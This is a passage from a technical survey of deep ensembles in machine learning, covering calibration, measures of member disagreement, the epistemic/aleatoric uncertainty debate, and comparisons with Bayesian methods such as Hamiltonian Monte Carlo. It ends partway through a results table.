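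All of these tests used unshifted data. Under shift, a user has no labelled examples for choosing the best temperature. The 2019 benchmark is closer to that situation because it fixed the temperature in advance. Ashukha and colleagues also report that log-likelihood at the best temperature has a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so the deep ensemble equivalent in large part measures how often a method is right.

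### Pretrained networks

Most of these studies trained networks from scratch, but many users now fine-tune a network that somebody else has trained on a large dataset, adjusting it to their own task. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared methods in this setting, using datasets from the WILDS collection in which the shift arises in practice. For example, a network that has learned to identify animals in pictures from some camera traps has to identify them in pictures from new locations.

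On the three image classification tasks, ensembles of convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated under shift than any method based on one network. Ensembles of dropout networks, or of networks trained with another approximate Bayesian method, did only slightly better than ordinary ensembles. On the two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star rating of a product review, ensembles of fine-tuned language models were no more accurate than one model and in almost every case no better calibrated. Variational inference in the last layer gave the highest accuracy.

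Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights and converged to the same minimum. Shared starting weights cannot be the whole explanation, because the image networks also shared pretrained weights, differing at the start only in their last layers, and their ensembles worked. The amount of training was also similar, with 84,000 weight updates for the toxic comments and 97,000 for the camera traps. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, so the failure may be specific to that design.

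The study also measured whether the calibration errors came from overconfidence or underconfidence. Averaging nearly always lowered confidence, which improved calibration when the individual networks were overconfident. When they were already fairly well calibrated, the ensemble tended to be underconfident.

### Why the average needs its own temperature

A short argument by Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explains this underconfidence. A member's confidence is the probability it gives to its own favourite class, ŷₘ. The ensemble's confidence is the average probability that the members give to the ensemble's favourite, ŷ. No member gives ŷ a higher probability than it gives its own favourite, so

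$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(\hat y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(\hat y_m)$$

A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. If the members and the ensemble were all calibrated, the ensemble could therefore be no more accurate than its members on average. Ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members has to be underconfident.

Two weather forecasters can illustrate the mechanism. It rains on half of all days. Each forecaster has an instrument that is right 80% of the time, and the two instruments make their mistakes independently. Each forecaster says 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 0.8, their average is 0.8, but the chance of rain is

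$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.94$$

Their agreement is itself evidence, and the average ignores it.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measured the size of the effect for yes-or-no outcomes. A calibrated forecaster who announces a probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). They define the deviation from calibration as the actual squared error minus this amount, averaged over all inputs:

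$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

A positive value indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. With equal weights, their result for the average of M members becomes

$$\text{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{DC}(p_m) \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_m(p_m)\right]$$

Averaging the members' probabilities lowers the squared error by their variance and raises p(1 − p) by the same amount, which explains the factor of two. The disagreement that improves an ensemble's Brier score therefore also lowers its confidence relative to its accuracy. This may cancel the members' overconfidence if they have any, but if they are calibrated and disagree at all, the average is underconfident.

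Rahaman and Thiery demonstrated both cases on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| One network, rescaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of rescaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
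| Average, rescaled afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The ordinary networks were overconfident, and averaging them reduced their calibration error. Rescaling each network before averaging made the members almost calibrated, but their average was much worse calibrated than any of them. This follows from the inequality above. The rescaled members' average confidence can exceed their accuracy by no more than the calibration error, so it is at most 72.9%. The ensemble's confidence cannot be higher than that, and its accuracy is 78.4%, so it is underconfident. The ensemble still has a better NLL and Brier score than a rescaled single network, because its predictions are more informative.

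The problem is worse with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks less confident. With only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, calibration error rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for 15, while the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Averaging the 15 networks' predictions and then fitting one temperature reduced the calibration error to 3.2%. The best temperature was always below 1, which sharpens the probabilities.

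The usual advice is therefore to average first and rescale afterwards. The order matters less, though, than whether the user calibrates the average or the individual members. Rahaman and Thiery also applied a shared temperature to the members before averaging, choosing the temperature that gave the average the best score. The members were slightly overconfident, but their average was nearly calibrated, and the results were about as good as those from rescaling afterwards.

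The measure used to fit the temperatures also matters. Wu and Gales fitted theirs by minimising the expected calibration error, which is not a proper score. On one of their CIFAR-100 ensembles, this lowered the calibration error from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised the NLL from 0.670 to 0.685.

### Scaling noise and disagreement separately

A single temperature makes every prediction sharper or every prediction softer. An ensemble may need both at once, if it is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. *JUCAL* presents a method with two adjustable constants. Let fₘ be the logits of member m and f̄ the average of the members' logits. The adjusted prediction is

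$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2\, f_m}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature applied to every member and is meant to control aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ scales each member's distance from the average and is meant to control epistemic uncertainty. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary ensemble, and setting c₂ to 0 makes the members identical. The user tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data, which requires no further training or access to the networks' weights.

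In a two-class problem, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. In an ensemble of two members, both might give a difference of 2 on a familiar input, while on an unfamiliar input one gives 1 and the other 3. The table shows the probability of the favoured class.

| Adjustment | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
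| One temperature of 3.1 after averaging | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Tripling the disagreement lowers confidence only where the members disagree. The single temperature lowers confidence by the same amount on the unfamiliar input, but badly degrades the prediction on the familiar one.

In tests with fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, JUCAL lowered the NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It also made prediction sets, which are lists of classes chosen to contain the right answer with a given frequency, up to 20% smaller at the same frequency. In some cases, five members with JUCAL beat temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50, which would cut the computation needed for prediction by a factor of ten. These are the best cases, and the authors describe the work as preliminary.

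The results are evidence that disagreement helps locate inputs on which the average is too confident. They do not establish that c₂ calibrates epistemic uncertainty itself, because the method chooses both constants by the NLL, which measures only the quality of the averaged prediction. The held-out examples also come from ordinary validation data, and if few of them are unfamiliar inputs, they provide little information about how much to scale the disagreement on such inputs.

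### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods try to keep the benefits of an ensemble while sharing most of the work between members. BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores one shared weight matrix W for each layer and gives every member two short vectors, rₘ and sₘ. Member m multiplies each entry of W by the matching entry of the vectors' product:

$$W_m = W \circ \left(r_m s_m^{\top}\right)$$

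A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Five separate members would need five million, while a five-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,010,000. This saves storage but not computation, because each member still has to process the input.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output), which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2021, saves computation as well. One network takes in several training examples at once and has a separate output for each, so it has to learn several nearly independent classifiers in one set of weights. At test time the user puts the same input in every input position and averages the outputs, which takes one run instead of M. The classifiers share one network's capacity, which limits how many will fit.

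For language models, whose weights may take up many gigabytes, users can build an ensemble out of low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, each member adds 65,536 parameters, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million that all members share. Training also needs less memory, but each prediction still requires running every member separately.

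Members in all three designs share most of their weights, so they may make similar mistakes. Seligmann and colleagues tested a Bayesian relative of BatchEnsemble that also varies the weights through products of two vectors. It did no better than ordinary variational inference on the fine-tuned image networks, and they concluded that the small variations could not represent several distinct minima. But it was the best calibrated of all the methods on a regression task with networks trained from scratch. Members built from low-rank adapters usually start as exact copies of the pretrained model, because one of the two thin matrices in each adapter starts at zero. If a common starting point caused the DistilBERT ensembles to fail, it could also hurt adapter ensembles.

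Snapshot ensembles avoid separate training runs but do not reduce storage or the computation needed for prediction. Distillation reduces both to the level of a single network by training one network to imitate the ensemble's average prediction. Because that network learns only the average, it does not provide a measure of disagreement between the members, which users also want from an ensemble.

### Evidence from 2026

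In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and place them among the most computationally demanding methods. They find that the best estimates come from methods whose members are whole networks in different minima of the loss. They rate some methods that need much less computation as equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. These methods run one network once and measure how far its internal representation of an input lies from those of the training examples.

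Engineers at NVIDIA and elsewhere train neural networks to replace slow simulations of airflow and car crashes, and they need to know when to distrust the network and run the simulation instead. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, compared deep ensembles on this problem with a version of dropout that learns its own dropout rates and with a Gaussian process attached to the end of the network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

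On a car aerodynamics dataset, all three methods generally gave higher uncertainty where their predictions were less accurate. After rescaling on validation data, their intervals contained about the right share of outcomes for cars similar to those in the training set. But the methods' ranking changed with the dataset and the criterion. Tangsali and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose a method based on the decision they have to make.

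The decision matters when calculating drag, the part of the air's force that opposes a car's motion. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so its uncertainty depends on whether errors in different places reinforce or cancel. If the pressure forces on two patches each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 2 when the errors are always equal, about 1.4 when they are independent, and 0 when they are exactly opposite. The uncertainty in drag therefore can't be calculated from the separate uncertainties of the patches alone. Each ensemble member predicts the complete pressure field, as does each run of a dropout network, so an engineer can calculate the drag from every prediction and measure the spread of the results.

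## Where disagreement comes from and how it is measured

An engineer who measures the spread of an ensemble's drag estimates relies on the members learning different functions from the same data. They can do so because an overparameterised network can fit the training examples with many functions that differ elsewhere, and its random starting weights influence which one it learns.

Two networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 50 units allows about 3 × 10⁶⁴ such rearrangements. To find out whether two ensemble members differ in function, researchers have to compare their predictions.

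### Disagreement within one run and between runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, made this comparison with three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose test accuracies were 64%, 71% and 90%. Their basic measure of disagreement was the share of test images on which two networks chose different classes.

They first saved copies of the smallest network at different points in one training run. The copies had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from separate runs had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and their predictions differed much more.

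The team then sampled networks around a single trained solution in four ways. They moved the weights in random directions, applied dropout, or drew weights from one of two Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. One Gaussian treated every weight as independent, while the other followed the main directions in which the weights had moved. Some of the sampled networks were far from the solution in weight space, but their predictions were still close to the solution's predictions.

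Inaccurate networks can disagree simply because they make random mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the error rate. They also worked out how large it would be if two networks made their mistakes independently. For accuracies a and a\* and C classes, the expected share of images on which they differ is

$$a(1-a^*) + a^*(1-a) + (1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

Two networks that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. Independently trained networks disagreed less than this, so they share some of their mistakes. They still had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than networks sampled around one solution, and this advantage was larger with harder datasets and stronger networks.

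The gap was also large on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues fed house numbers from SVHN to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the predictions of five networks diverged from their average.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along the main recent directions | 0.087 |
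| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues describe these figures as averages, but their printed formula is a sum over the networks, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute values. Networks from independent runs diverged 2.5 times as much as networks from a single run and 11 times as much as samples from the simplest Gaussian. They argue that this explains why ensembles beat variational inference under dataset shift, since variational methods usually describe the region around one solution. Their evidence is indirect because they used the Gaussians as a stand-in for variational inference.

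Another sampling method is designed to visit several solutions in one run, working in cycles like a snapshot ensemble. It too produced less disagreement than independent runs when Fort and colleagues compared its cycles with them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They also found that the two sources of randomness in an ordinary ensemble, the starting weights and the order of the training examples, each produced disagreement, but the starting weights mattered more. When both were held fixed, runs on one type of chip (a TPU) always produced the same function, while runs on graphics processors still gave slightly different predictions.

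### Variance and mutual information

Counting different answers ignores changes in confidence, so researchers usually measure disagreement from the full predicted distributions. One common measure is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. With pₘₖ as the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄ₖ as the average over members,

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{mk}-\bar p_k)^2$$

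This is also the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. The other common measure is mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{mk}\ln\frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}$$

The second form is the members' average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ensemble prediction. If a member is picked at random and an outcome is drawn from its prediction, mutual information is how much, on average, the outcome reveals about which member was picked. Mutual information is zero when all the members make the same prediction.

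Suppose two ensembles predict the answer to a yes-or-no question. In ensemble A, every member assigns 50% to each answer. In ensemble B, half the members assign 99% to yes and 1% to no, and the other half assign the reverse. Entropy and mutual information are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Quantity | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| NLL, whatever happens | 0.693 | 0.693 |
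| Brier score, whatever happens | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.480 |

A's uncertainty is usually interpreted as aleatoric and B's as almost entirely epistemic. If the outcome really is a coin toss, however, every member of A is right, while B's members are all badly wrong even though their average is perfect. Their disagreement would suggest that a better model could predict the outcome, when no model could, and this error can't be detected from the scores.

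The two measures can also rank inputs differently. Suppose that on one input, half the members give a class a probability of 0.45 and half give it 0.55, while on another, half give it 0 and half give it 0.10. The variance is 0.005 for both inputs, but the mutual information is 0.005 for the first and 0.036 for the second. Like the NLL, mutual information is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

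### How disagreement came to be called epistemic uncertainty

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made the modest claim that ensembles capture "model uncertainty" by averaging over several models consistent with the training data. Their numerical tests used the negative log-likelihood, Brier score, entropy and confidence of the averaged prediction. A footnote defined disagreement as the sum of the members' divergences from the average, which equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of members. They used disagreement to find the images on which the members agreed most and least, and called this a qualitative way to evaluate uncertainty. They did not test whether disagreement measured what the networks had failed to learn.

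The division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts came from Bayesian work. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) traces its popularity to Houlsby and colleagues in 2011 and to Stefan Depeweg. Houlsby and colleagues were studying active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. They used mutual information to find the examples whose labels would reveal most about the model's parameters.

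Depeweg and colleagues developed the division in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) and *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). Their networks had latent variables, extra random inputs that let them represent noise. They used the division for active learning and for reinforcement learning, where it separated the risk due to a faulty model from the risk due to noise.

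*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the formula. Once a model is fixed, there is no doubt about which model is right, so the entropy of its prediction measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Because the right model is unknown, the formula averages this entropy over the posterior. Subtracting that average from the total entropy leaves the mutual information, which is taken as epistemic uncertainty.

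To apply the formula to a deep ensemble, researchers replace the average over the posterior with an average over the members. Wimmer and colleagues warn that five or ten networks give a coarse approximation that will tend to miss the less likely models. The substitution also assumes that the members represent the posterior, which must be justified separately. In 2019 Fort and colleagues described capturing diverse solutions as crucial for quantifying epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey calls the division of uncertainty "a modeling convention" rather than a property of the data.

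### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. They compare the belief that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely with the belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails. They measure entropy in bits, so its maximum for two outcomes is 1.

Both beliefs have a total entropy of 1, but the mutual information is 0.28 for the first and 1 for the second. Wimmer and colleagues think the first should have the higher mutual information, because many people treat that belief as complete ignorance, while someone who holds the second already knows that every toss will come out the same.

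How strong this objection is depends on what epistemic uncertainty means. If it means how little someone knows about the coin, the first belief should score higher, but if it means how much learning the coin's bias would improve their prediction of the next toss, mutual information ranks the two beliefs correctly. Under the second belief, knowing the bias would tell them the result of the next toss, while under the first it might show only that the coin is fair. Using variance instead does not avoid the objection, because the summed variance is also higher for the second belief (0.50, compared with 0.17 for the first).

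Another objection is that mutual information depends on where the probabilities lie as well as how widely they spread. Wimmer and colleagues report a mutual information of 0.04 for a probability spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.08 for one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is real but much smaller than they state. Variance avoids this objection because it is the same for both ranges.

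The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, so it can also be wrong when they are. Wimmer and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten networks, trained on between 1% and 100% of the training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew, though they had expected it to rise towards its true value. The noise in the images did not depend on how many the networks had seen, so part of the estimate reflected a lack of training data rather than noise.

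In another test they shrank the images, some to 3 × 3 pixels or fewer. The aleatoric estimate rose, as it should when an image contains less information. Mutual information stayed very low even where accuracy collapsed. They had expected it to rise somewhat too, which is debatable, because no amount of learning would make a digit readable in an image that no longer shows one.

They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Both kinds of uncertainty rose in the deep ensemble. With a Laplace approximation, which samples around one trained network, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic part. The division of uncertainty for the same inputs therefore depended on the method.

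### One member or the whole ensemble

Alamri, Caprio and Brown argued in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (July 2026) that nothing in the formula makes disagreement epistemic. In their account, whether to call it epistemic depends on which model the user will deploy.

They start from the subjective risk, which is the expected loss of the true distribution when outcomes are drawn from the model's own prediction. With the log score, this risk is −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, where q is the model's prediction and p is the true distribution. It is large when the model gives substantial probability to outcomes that almost never happen.

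Suppose a company trains several networks but will deploy only one, chosen at random. Its expected risk is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p) + I + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

The mutual information I is a separate term here and reflects doubt about which network the company will use. If the company instead deploys the average of all the networks, the choice disappears and the risk is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p) + H(\bar p)$$

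The two totals are equal because the entropy of the average includes the mutual information. In ensemble B, a company that deploys one member would count 0.637 nats as epistemic and 0.056 as aleatoric. If it deploys the average, it has a single entropy of 0.693 nats, conventionally called aleatoric.

The argument also explains why researchers have several rival measures of uncertainty, since on this view each measure corresponds to a different loss. With the log score, the disagreement term is mutual information, and with squared error it is variance.

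Alamri and colleagues say that disagreement can also count as useful diversity. When they treat the training data as random, disagreement is subtracted in the formula for the ensemble's risk, and they conclude that users should want more of it. But the formula's entropy term adds an equal amount of disagreement back, so the formula doesn't show that disagreement lowers the subjective risk.

### A test on El Niño forecasts

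*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) tested the division on forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña, the corresponding cooling. It used climate simulations running from 1850 to 2100, so predictions about a future climate could be checked against known outcomes. Each network used three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict a class for each of the next 24 months, with four possible classes ranging from La Niña to El Niño.

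One study trained three ensembles of 100 networks each, one per period, on simulated data for 1850–1949, 1850–2024 and 1850–2098. It measured epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the members' probabilities and aleatoric uncertainty by the members' average entropy.

On the climate of 1850–1949, average entropy was low for short-range forecasts made in winter, which are known to be easier, and higher for forecasts that spanned spring, which are known to be hard. Disagreement on the same test period was lower in the ensembles with more training data, as expected if disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

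The two measures then diverged as the simulated climate changed. The members' NLL began to worsen in the early to mid century, and disagreement rose from about 2040. NLL and disagreement both rose more in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later climate. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, average entropy fell, so the members became slightly more confident while their predictions got worse. A user who relied on average entropy alone would have missed the problem at that range.

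McAfee and Barnes distinguish disagreement, which equals the ensemble's improvement in Brier score over its average member, from the members' error. Disagreement rose most for the shortest forecasts, but the NLL worsened more, in relative terms, for those five to ten months ahead. Forecasts that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated most, although disagreement rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions. Disagreement cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs look the same as before. The study is good evidence that disagreement can warn of unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence that the amount of disagreement shows how wrong a forecast will be.

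### Training networks to disagree

If disagreement improves an ensemble, rewarding it during training might seem to help. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested this in 2017. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members. They trained the members together on a loss that can be written as

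$$\text{average member loss} - \lambda \times \text{disagreement}$$

A positive λ rewards disagreement, a negative λ penalises it, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary deep ensemble. The experiments tried four measures of disagreement, including the mutual information and the variance of the probabilities given to the correct class.

The effect depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three networks had an accuracy of 71.49%, which fell to 71.10% with λ = 0.5 and 70.16% with λ = 0.9.

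According to Abe and colleagues, extra disagreement harms ensembles of large networks because these networks are confident and correct on most images. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. If training pushes one of them down to 0.60, the other three can rise by at most 0.01 each. The average can then be no higher than 0.90, and the ensemble's NLL rises from 0.01 to at least 0.105. By contrast, two members that both give the correct class 0.5 can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the average. Small networks make more of these uncertain predictions, so extra disagreement harms them less.

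Abe and colleagues found that the images on which the reward produced the most disagreement were mostly ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. The reward would be harmless if it affected only the images that an ordinary ensemble gets wrong. They also found that large networks could benefit from the reward in regression, where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

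In these experiments, changing λ changes how much the members disagree, even when the training data and the network design stay the same. The amount of disagreement therefore can't be a direct measure of how much the data leave unknown.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained ensemble members directly on the loss of their average. This amounts to setting λ = 1 and measuring disagreement by the gap between the average member loss and the ensemble loss. Joint training lowered accuracy for all eight network designs they tried on ImageNet, even though the average is what users deploy. For five ResNet-18 networks, a common image design with 18 layers, accuracy fell from 68.10% with separate training to 62.74% with joint training. For five networks of a smaller design, SqueezeNet, it fell from 56.25% to 42.69%.

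The cause is called learner collusion. Suppose two members of a regression ensemble both correctly predict 5, then shift to 8 and 2. Their average is still 5, but their disagreement and their average squared error have both risen from 0 to 9. Because the training loss subtracts λ times the disagreement from the average error, it rises by 9(1 − λ). At λ = 1 the loss does not change, so it does not discourage the shift. Above 1 the loss keeps falling as the members move further apart, and it has no minimum.

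Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of collusion on four regression datasets. As λ approached 1, disagreement rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own squared error. They subtracted each member's constant offset from the group, which leaves the ensemble prediction unchanged, and about half of the disagreement disappeared at λ = 1. Removing a few members at random harmed jointly trained ensembles much more than independently trained ones, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training widened the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.

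Combining different network designs can also create disagreement, and it need not make any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,400 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each from four networks of similar quality. These did slightly better than single-design ensembles with equally good members. But the best ensembles contained the strongest networks, which disagreed very little.

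Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, argue that the benefit of an ensemble depends on how much its members disagree relative to how often they are wrong. They studied ensembles that decide by majority vote and calculated the ratio of the rate at which two members choose different classes to the members' average error rate. They proved that, under a mild condition on how often most members are wrong together, voting can reduce the average error rate by at most this ratio. If members with a 5% error rate disagree on 3% of inputs, the ratio is 0.6, so voting can lower the error rate to 2% at best. In their experiments, the ratio tended to fall below 1 once the members were large enough to fit their training data exactly, and the benefit of voting shrank. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, were an exception.

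## The case for reading disagreement as uncertainty about the model

The argument that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty starts from what the training data leave open. Suppose three measurements, at x = −1, 0 and 1, all give y = 0. Every curve of the form

$$y = c\,x\,(x^2-1)$$

passes through them, whatever the value of c. If five networks learn curves with c between −1 and 1, their predictions differ by at most 0.75 at x = 0.5, but by up to 48 at x = 3. The networks agree at the measured points, differ slightly between them and differ enormously far away. All five had the same evidence, so wherever they disagree, the evidence did not settle the answer.

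*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) uses this idea to explain why single networks are overconfident. Ordinary training picks one of the many models that fit the data, so it misses the uncertainty that would appear if the others also made predictions on a new input.

Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. If training always produces the flattest curve, every network learns c = 0, and they all make the same prediction at x = 3 even though the nearest measurement is two units away. Disagreement measures the amount of uncertainty only if the members are a fair sample of the models that remain plausible. For a Bayesian, that means a sample from the posterior, so much of the case depends on how closely an ensemble resembles one.

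### Averaging over the posterior

Wilson and Izmailov argue that the aim of Bayesian prediction is to calculate the average over the posterior accurately, which doesn't require a faithful picture of the whole posterior. Two sets of weights that give the same predictions are largely redundant, even if both are highly probable.

Ensembles have an advantage over methods that stay in one basin, a region of weights from which training leads to the same minimum. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two basins. Networks in the first predict about 0.9 for some class, and networks in the second predict about 0.3. One network from each basin gives the correct average of about 0.6, while a hundred networks from the first basin give about 0.9.

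Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a small regression problem where they could compute the posterior average almost exactly, by combining 200 long runs of a Monte Carlo method. They used this average as a reference for judging an ensemble of 50 networks and variational inference with independent weights. In the gaps between clusters of data, the ensemble's uncertainty was similar to the reference, while variational inference was far too confident. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble's predictive distribution closer to the reference, but drawing more samples from the variational approximation made almost no difference. This is fairly direct evidence for the epistemic reading, since uncertainty in those gaps comes mainly from the variety of curves that fit the data. However, it covers only one small problem.

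An ensemble with one network per basin still misses some of the variation within each basin. Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, fits a Gaussian around each member and draws 20 networks from each Gaussian. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower negative log-likelihood than an ordinary ensemble. It needed no extra training time, but each prediction took more computation.

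### Combining models or selecting one

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not present their method as Bayesian. Citing a 2000 note by Thomas Minka, they described Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection". It assumes that one model in the class is true, and it gives weight to several models only until the data identify the true one. In their view, ensembles combine models into a more powerful model, and should do better when no single model in the class is true.

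A coin example shows how Bayesian averaging differs from a fixed equal-weight average. Suppose the true chance of heads is 50%, but the only available models put it at 20% and 80%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the odds start even, they reach 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, after 53 heads and 47 tails. The Bayesian average then gives heads a probability of almost 0.8, while the equal-weight average gives the correct probability of 0.5.

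If deep ensembles worked like that fixed average, their disagreement could not measure ignorance. After a million tosses, the two models would still predict 0.2 and 0.8, even though an observer would have almost nothing left to learn from more tosses.

Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members of a deep ensemble all have the same design and train on the same data, so their predictions are not fixed in advance. In the coin example, every member would end up with the model that fits better, so all of them would predict 0.8 and the disagreement would vanish, as it does in the Bayesian average. As data accumulate, the ensemble should therefore converge on one function, as the posterior does. They add that this convergence is usually desirable for modern networks, which are flexible enough to contain good explanations of the data.

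The reply answers the objection as long as training finds the best fit. But members that end in different local minima, with different losses, could keep disagreeing no matter how much data they were trained on.

### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran a far larger test on a network of practical design in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They approximated the network's posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), then measured how closely methods that need less computation matched it.

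HMC is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It treats the network's weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is lowest where the posterior probability is highest. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion using gradients from the entire training set, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors.

The team ran it on 512 specialised chips. Their network had 20 layers and trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without the random cropping and flipping that researchers often use. Each sample took 70,248 simulation steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, 720 in total. The computation equalled more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

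To check convergence, they compared the variance of all the chains pooled with the variance inside each chain. A ratio near 1 means the chains cover the same range of values. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but it was very large for some individual weights. So the chains explored different weights but mostly gave the same range of predictions. Checks like this can't rule out an important region that every chain missed.

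The next table compares the methods with this reference. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's most probable class matches HMC's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower is better. Langevin sampling, Welling and Teh's method, adds noise to training steps. The cyclical version also adds momentum and repeatedly raises and lowers the step size.

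| Method | Agreement, clean images | Total variation, clean | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, distorted images | Total variation, distorted | Accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 86.0% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
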